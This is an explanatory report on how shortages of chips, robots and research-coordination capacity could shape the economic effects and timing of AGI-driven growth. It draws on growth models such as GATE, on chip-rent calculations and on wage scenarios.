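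Most models of automated research allow for some duplicated work but set no limit on the number of useful researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of ¾). If that held at any scale, a million times as many researchers would initially make a year's progress in 17 minutes. The paper acknowledges that the benefit of adding researchers could shrink as their number grows, and credits this point to Trammell.

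Trammell's own example is a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He proposes a ceiling:

**useful research effort = the smaller of (research effort available, effort that current tools can coordinate)**

Better tools raise the limit on how fast research can go. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. The pace of progress after AI automates research depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly than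 technology in general, automation might speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they learn. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers, such as better judgement about what to try. Nobody has properly measured how many AI researchers can usefully work together. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents and seeing when they begin to duplicate one another's work.

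Trammell's argument mainly affects estimates of when growth could become explosive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* in which AI automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. Trammell says no model so far has included the ceiling he describes, so the same growth could take longer or level off.

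### What this means for factories

The ceiling doesn't apply to copying a factory that already works. The one-year doubling time for robot factories assumes today's technology, so reaching it would take more construction and machines but no new discoveries. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up growth further but might not be enough without automated production.

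Trammell's argument matters more for shortening the doubling time. The two- to fourfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI management would require new ways of running factories, and engineers would have to test many of them on real production lines. The later fall in doubling times depends on further improvements of this kind.

How many tests can run at once depends on the industry. With a thousand lines making robot gearboxes, AI engineers could try a different change on each and share the results the same day, and every new factory would add more lines to test on. Chipmaking offers fewer chances to test. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory, so engineers who need to see a finished chip before choosing their next change get about four rounds a year. They can save time by testing a few steps separately, but this uses expensive machines that are also needed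 to fill customers' orders. Lithography probably offers the fewest chances, because ASML builds fewer than one EUV machine a week.

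## How does scarce hardware change forecasts of AGI's economic effects?

The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any job a person can, would have to run on whatever hardware existed when it arrived. A standard formula from growth economics gives a rough idea of how much it could add to output:

**output = technology × capital^0.35 × labour^0.65**

Capital means buildings, machines and other equipment. The exponents are roughly the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Because the labour exponent is below one, output grows by a smaller percentage than the workforce if capital stays the same.

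In 2025, OpenAI's hardware could notionally support 7 million AI workers. If that many joined the 135 million full-time workers in the United States and could do any of their jobs, labour would rise by 5.2% and output by about 3%. If 100 million joined, labour would rise by 74% and output by 43%.

People would not automatically share in that gain. With 100 million AI workers competing to use the same equipment, the formula gives wages 18% lower than before and income for the owners of capital 43% higher. If companies then built 74% more equipment, output would be 74% above its starting level and wages would return to their starting level.

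### If there are too few robots

The formula treats a lawyer and a roofer as interchangeable, but an AI worker without a robot can replace only the lawyer. Epoch AI has modelled this case by separating work that people can do remotely from work they can't. It used a language model to sort the tasks in an American government database of occupations, and found that about 34% could be done remotely. The two kinds of work combine like this:

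**labour = [0.34 × digital^ρ + 0.66 × physical^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Digital and physical labour are measured relative to today's amounts, so both start at 1. The value of ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other:

**σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)**

The effect of scarce hardware depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between software and builders. More software can make up for a lack of builders if σ is very high. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the whole economy.

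The table shows the results of the first formula using this version of labour, with capital still fixed. In the last column, robots also do the work of 45 million people, half of America's physical labour.

| AI workers added | Gain in output if all work is interchangeable | Gain if σ is 0.5, without robots | Gain if σ is 0.5, with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| 100 million | 43% | 19% | 48% |
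| 1 billion | 300% | 29% | 67% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 31% | 71% |

A shortage of robots cuts the gain from 100 million AI workers by more than half. It also means that extra chips eventually add little, because going from 100 million AI workers to an unlimited number adds only 12 percentage points. Robots doing the work of 45 million people would add 29 points. At a third of human speed, that would take about 56 million robots, far more than factories are likely to have built by the end of 2030.

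Office workers could also take up physical jobs. If half of them did, the gain from 100 million AI workers would rise from 19% to 32%. They would have good reason to switch, since the model implies that if none did, pay for digital work would fall by about 85% and pay for physical work would rise by about 55%.

Epoch's own results are larger because its model leaves out capital. With σ at 0.5 and half of the displaced office workers switching, American output roughly doubles once digital labour has grown 100- to 1,000-fold. With σ at 10, output grows more than tenfold. Epoch considers the second result more likely, mainly because output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though about a third of American workers moved to working from home during the pandemic. Most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled labour, a rough stand-in for digital and physical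 work, fall between 1 and 3, or perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias.

The jobs that moved home in 2020 were the ones suited to remote work, so the experience is weak evidence about whether software can replace a plumber. The amount of office work also didn't grow 100-fold, and two kinds of labour might replace each other easily when the balance shifts a little but hardly at all when it shifts that much. Epoch chose 0.5 as a pessimistic limit for the elasticity of substitution, based on how poorly other goods substitute for food. For very large numbers of AI workers without robots, a value near 0.5 seems more plausible than 10.

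### A model in which chips become workers

These calculations take the number of AI workers as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead calculates how many an economy would choose to build. It has three modules:

- The development module turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software.
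- The automation module divides this compute between training and running AI. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the number of digital workers on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs.
- The economic module combines digital workers, people, capital and natural resources to produce output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

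An imaginary planner decides how much to invest each year, aiming for the most valuable stream of consumption over the long run.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), limits hardware in three ways. Chips lose about 30% of their value a year through wear and obsolescence. Waste heat also puts a ceiling on total computing, but the ceiling equals about 7 million billion H100s, so it has no effect on any forecast for the next few decades. The limit that matters is the extra cost of expanding quickly:

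**cost compared with normal = [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × g)**

Here *g* is the computing power bought in a year divided by the existing stock, *a* is a length of time that sets when rapid expansion becomes expensive, and χ sets how steeply the cost then rises. The paper uses values of χ above 2. If *a* is one year and χ is 3, buying as much computing power as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and buying twice that amount costs 4.3 times the normal price.

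In GATE, a buyer can always get more chips by paying more. In practice, a chip factory takes years to build at any price, and the paper acknowledges that manufacturing capacity could limit growth in ways its cost formula doesn't capture.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, annual growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its historical rate of about 3% while AI is automating the economy. Investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, and most of it comes before AI has produced much, because the model's planner expects a large payoff. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They had expected the tasks that AI couldn't do to hold growth back more, because GATE treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

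The model's early predictions were far too high. It put AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while spending on AI chips and data centres is only approaching $1 trillion in 2026. It also forecast 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". Economists discussing the model in the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted similarly to that figure.

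Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic by adding uncertainty for investors and assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. This cut initial investment to 15% of world output, still many times the real figure. When they also assumed that displaced workers could not change jobs, growth was 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

GATE's most serious omission for forecasts about hardware is robots, because it assumes that AI running in a data centre can do every task, including physical ones. It also leaves out advances in other technologies, which would raise growth, and it can't predict wages or prices because a planner makes all the decisions. GATE is therefore stronger evidence that partial automation could speed up growth a lot than it is that the world could build the necessary hardware on time.

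### What would a chip rent for?

In a market, prices would decide which jobs get the scarce chips. If a chip can do work worth much more than its rent, companies bid the rent up until only the most valuable uses are still worth paying for. The lowest wage at which replacing a person saves money is:

**break-even wage = hourly rent of a chip ÷ hours of human work it does in an hour**

The cost of owning a chip sets a floor on its rent, which varies by supplier and contract. A site with 480,000 Blackwell GPUs costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $2 an hour to house, power and run each GPU. Thirty AI workers per GPU, each doing eight hours of work a day, do 240 hours in total, or 10 for each hour the GPU runs. The break-even wage is therefore about 20 cents an hour, excluding the cost of developing the model.

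If AGI needed as much computing as a human brain, one H100 might run only one AI worker, which would do a third as much work per hour as a person. caseymilkweed calculated that Amazon charged about $12 an hour to rent an H100. At that price, an AI worker would be cheaper than a person only if the person were paid more than $36 an hour.

Neither rent would last if AI could suddenly do every office job. An invented example shows how the rent would depend on the number of chips. It divides the world's billion knowledge workers into 50 million whose work is worth $100 an hour, 200 million at $40 and 750 million at $10.

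| AI workers the chips can run | Least valuable work they do | Rent for one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | $40 an hour | $400 an hour |
| 270 million | $10 an hour | $100 an hour |
| More than 1 billion | All of it | Falls towards the $2 cost |

The first row shows what the world's chips could have run in mid-2026 while keeping their other uses. Companies would automate all of the $100 work, some of the $40 work and none of the $10 work. AI would be technically able to do a billion jobs but would take only 80 million of them.

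A rent of $400 is probably too high, because it would bring in more than $9 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of what Potlogea and Ho estimate all the world's workers earn. Producing so much more legal advice and software would also make each hour of that work less valuable. But even a tenth of that rent would be 20 times the cost of running the GPU, which would give chipmakers and their customers a strong reason to expand.

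Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. If AI could fully replace the engineer, customers would bid up the price of chips until much of that gap closed. The gap suggests that AI's limited ability restricted its use more than the supply of chips did.

If chips were scarce, much of the gain would also go to whoever owned or designed them, and official figures might miss some of it. Epoch AI estimates that American statistics have understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. It thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

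### Would scarce chips protect wages?

The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a producer should concentrate on whatever it gives up least to do. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because she would lose legal fees for every hour she spent typing.

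In the example above, a GPU doing design work earns $400 an hour. If it spent that hour doing bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours, the company would give up $40 for each hour of the person's work it replaced. The company would therefore rather pay a bookkeeper $15 an hour, even if the AI kept better books. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of the argument in which AI is to people as people are to ants. The AI might still trade with people, since its time has other uses.

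Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion from the same mechanism. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as computing expands, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages then move towards the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work.

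Both sides agree that the cost of replacing a worker with AI limits the worker's wage, but they disagree about how high that cost will stay. In the example, that limit is $40 an hour when chips can run 80 million AI workers, $10 when they can run 270 million, and around 20 cents when rents fall to the cost of a GPU. Since the number of AI workers could multiply several times a year, comparative advantage might protect office wages for only a few years.

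The limit would stay higher if there were always more valuable work for new chips to do. This is the case in Restrepo's model, where output eventually rises in proportion to computing and labour. People's work then adds as much to output as the computing needed to do the same work, but their share of income shrinks towards zero as computing grows. For example, wages would be about 9% of total income if all the world's chips did ten times as much work as all its people, and 1% if they did 100 times as much.

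Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that Restrepo's predictions describe a world with abundant computing. Those predictions don't cover how wages would change on the way there, while chips and robots are still scarce. Comparative advantage is most useful for thinking about that period. But it guarantees only that people have work worth doing, not that the pay covers rent and food. If data centres push up the price of electricity and land, people could keep their jobs and still become poorer.

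*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy until 2030 to calculate wages during the transition. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. In the model, companies can add capital only gradually, so more of the gain goes to capital owners in the early years. In the long run, capital catches up and wages typically rise.

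| Scenario for 2030 | Effect of AI on output | What happens to work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Office and other cognitive employment falls by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34% more. The share of income going to labour falls from 60% to 45%. These changes are smaller than in the 100-million-worker example, but they go in the same direction because Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid progress in robots. They don't separate chips from other capital, so the paper can't show what a shortage of chips alone would do. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

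In these models, manual workers' gain depends on a shortage of robots. This gain would shrink as factories built more robots, because the break-even formula applies to robots as well as chips.

### A few million AI workers in a research laboratory

Seven million AI workers would add about 3% to American output, or about 0.1% to the world's. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers, so seven million AI researchers would outnumber their staff 700 to one. If AI workers are most useful in AI research, they could have a large effect long before there were enough chips to change the wider economy.

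AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an article in *Inference Magazine*, argues that computing power for experiments limits AI laboratories more than the number of researchers does. The article's guess is that a laboratory uses about 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. If the AI researchers had no better ideas than the laboratory's existing staff, the laboratory should use the chips for experiments instead of running AI researchers.

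The article quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who thought that ten times as much computing might make the work five times faster. That implies:

**relative speed of research = (relative amount of computing)^0.7**

AI 2027 assumes that AI researchers use 6% of the leading company's computing. If half of the company's computing goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, this leaves 12% less for other research uses and slows research by about 9%. The AI researchers would have to make each experiment about 10% more useful to make up for the lost computing. If experiments get only 10% of the company's computing and the AI researchers' share comes entirely out of that, research slows by nearly half, and they would have to make each experiment almost twice as useful.

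The lower hurdle looks easy for the superintelligent researchers AI 2027 describes, and even the higher one might be. Both would be harder for AI that only matched a good human researcher. Scarcity pricing also makes research more expensive, because a laboratory gives up $100 or $400 an hour for each chip it uses for research instead of renting out. A company that thought its rivals were close behind might pay that cost anyway.

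### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and judged that AI able to do everything people do was about as likely as not to cause such growth.

Their argument, as Potlogea and Ho summarise it, starts from the fact that investment can increase the number of AI workers much faster than the number of people. In the formula at the start of this section, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Once chips and robots can do people's work, an economy can reinvest its output in both and keep growing without diminishing returns. More workers also means more inventors, so doubling both might more than double output. Even without that extra output, growth could pass 30% if AI labour expanded fast enough. With capital fixed,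 this would require the total workforce to grow by about 50% a year.

The main objection is that whatever AI can't do becomes a larger part of the economy, which economists call the Baumol effect. Farming once made up most of many countries' output. Machines made it much more productive, and it is now 1–2% of the American economy, so even doubling farm productivity would hardly affect growth. If office work's share shrank in the same way, the economy would depend on care, construction and other work that still needed people or robots.

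The *Inference Magazine* article forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9% a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the low end, because of such bottlenecks. It also notes that earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power for American machines until 1920.

GATE weakens the Baumol objection but doesn't remove it. It shows that growth can accelerate well before AI can do every task, even when tasks are complements. But its digital workers can take on physical tasks as soon as they have enough computing power, so the model leaves out the need for robots, which may be the largest bottleneck.

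More inventors might not help much at first either. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks slow the research. They consider this a low estimate, since it omits some feedback between research and automation.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. That seems right for the long run, but whether it happens in a given decade depends heavily on which hardware is scarce.

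### When growth would speed up

Suppose AI that could do any job, with a robot body where needed, arrived at the end of 2027. If each AI worker needed about as much computing as today's models do, the world's chips could run roughly a billion of them. If each needed as much computing as a human brain, the chips could run about 125 million. The table shows when the growing number of AI workers or robots would add 10% and then 30% a year to world output.

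The first three rows assume there are always enough robot bodies. The last row assumes unlimited digital labour, an elasticity of 0.5 and 2 billion people doing physical work. It also assumes that robot production reaches 10 million in 2031 and then doubles every year, and that each robot works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed.

| What is scarce | Adds 10% a year | Adds 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
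| Neither: a billion AI workers, growing 2.5-fold a year | 2028 | 2029 |
| Chips: 125 million AI workers, growing 2.5-fold a year | 2030 | 2031 |
| Chips: 125 million AI workers, growing 1.6-fold a year | 2033 | 2039 |
| Robots | 2037 | 2039 |

Every row holds other capital fixed, which understates growth, and treats every AI worker and robot as employed from the first day, which overstates it. The rows also leave out the one-off jump in output when the first AI workers start. The differences between the rows are more informative than the dates.

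A shortage of chips delays rapid growth by about two years if chip production keeps up its recent pace. That estimate leaves out improvements in software, so the delay could be shorter. If better software let the same chips run 4 to 10 times as many AI workers each year, the number of AI workers would grow from 125 million to a billion in less than a year. A long delay requires both slow growth in chip production and little progress in software.

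The date in the robot row is harder to bring forward with software. Robots working at human speed would each do three times as much work, but factories would still have to build hundreds of millions of them. Until they did, office work would be cheap and manual workers would be in great demand. Output might jump by something like the 31% in the American example, then grow only as fast as companies could find more people or robots for physical work.

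In an Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman discussed a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035 and joked that economists would call it insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low. In the table, growth reaches 10% before 2035 if chips keep multiplying and robots are plentiful, but not until about 2037 if robots are scarce.
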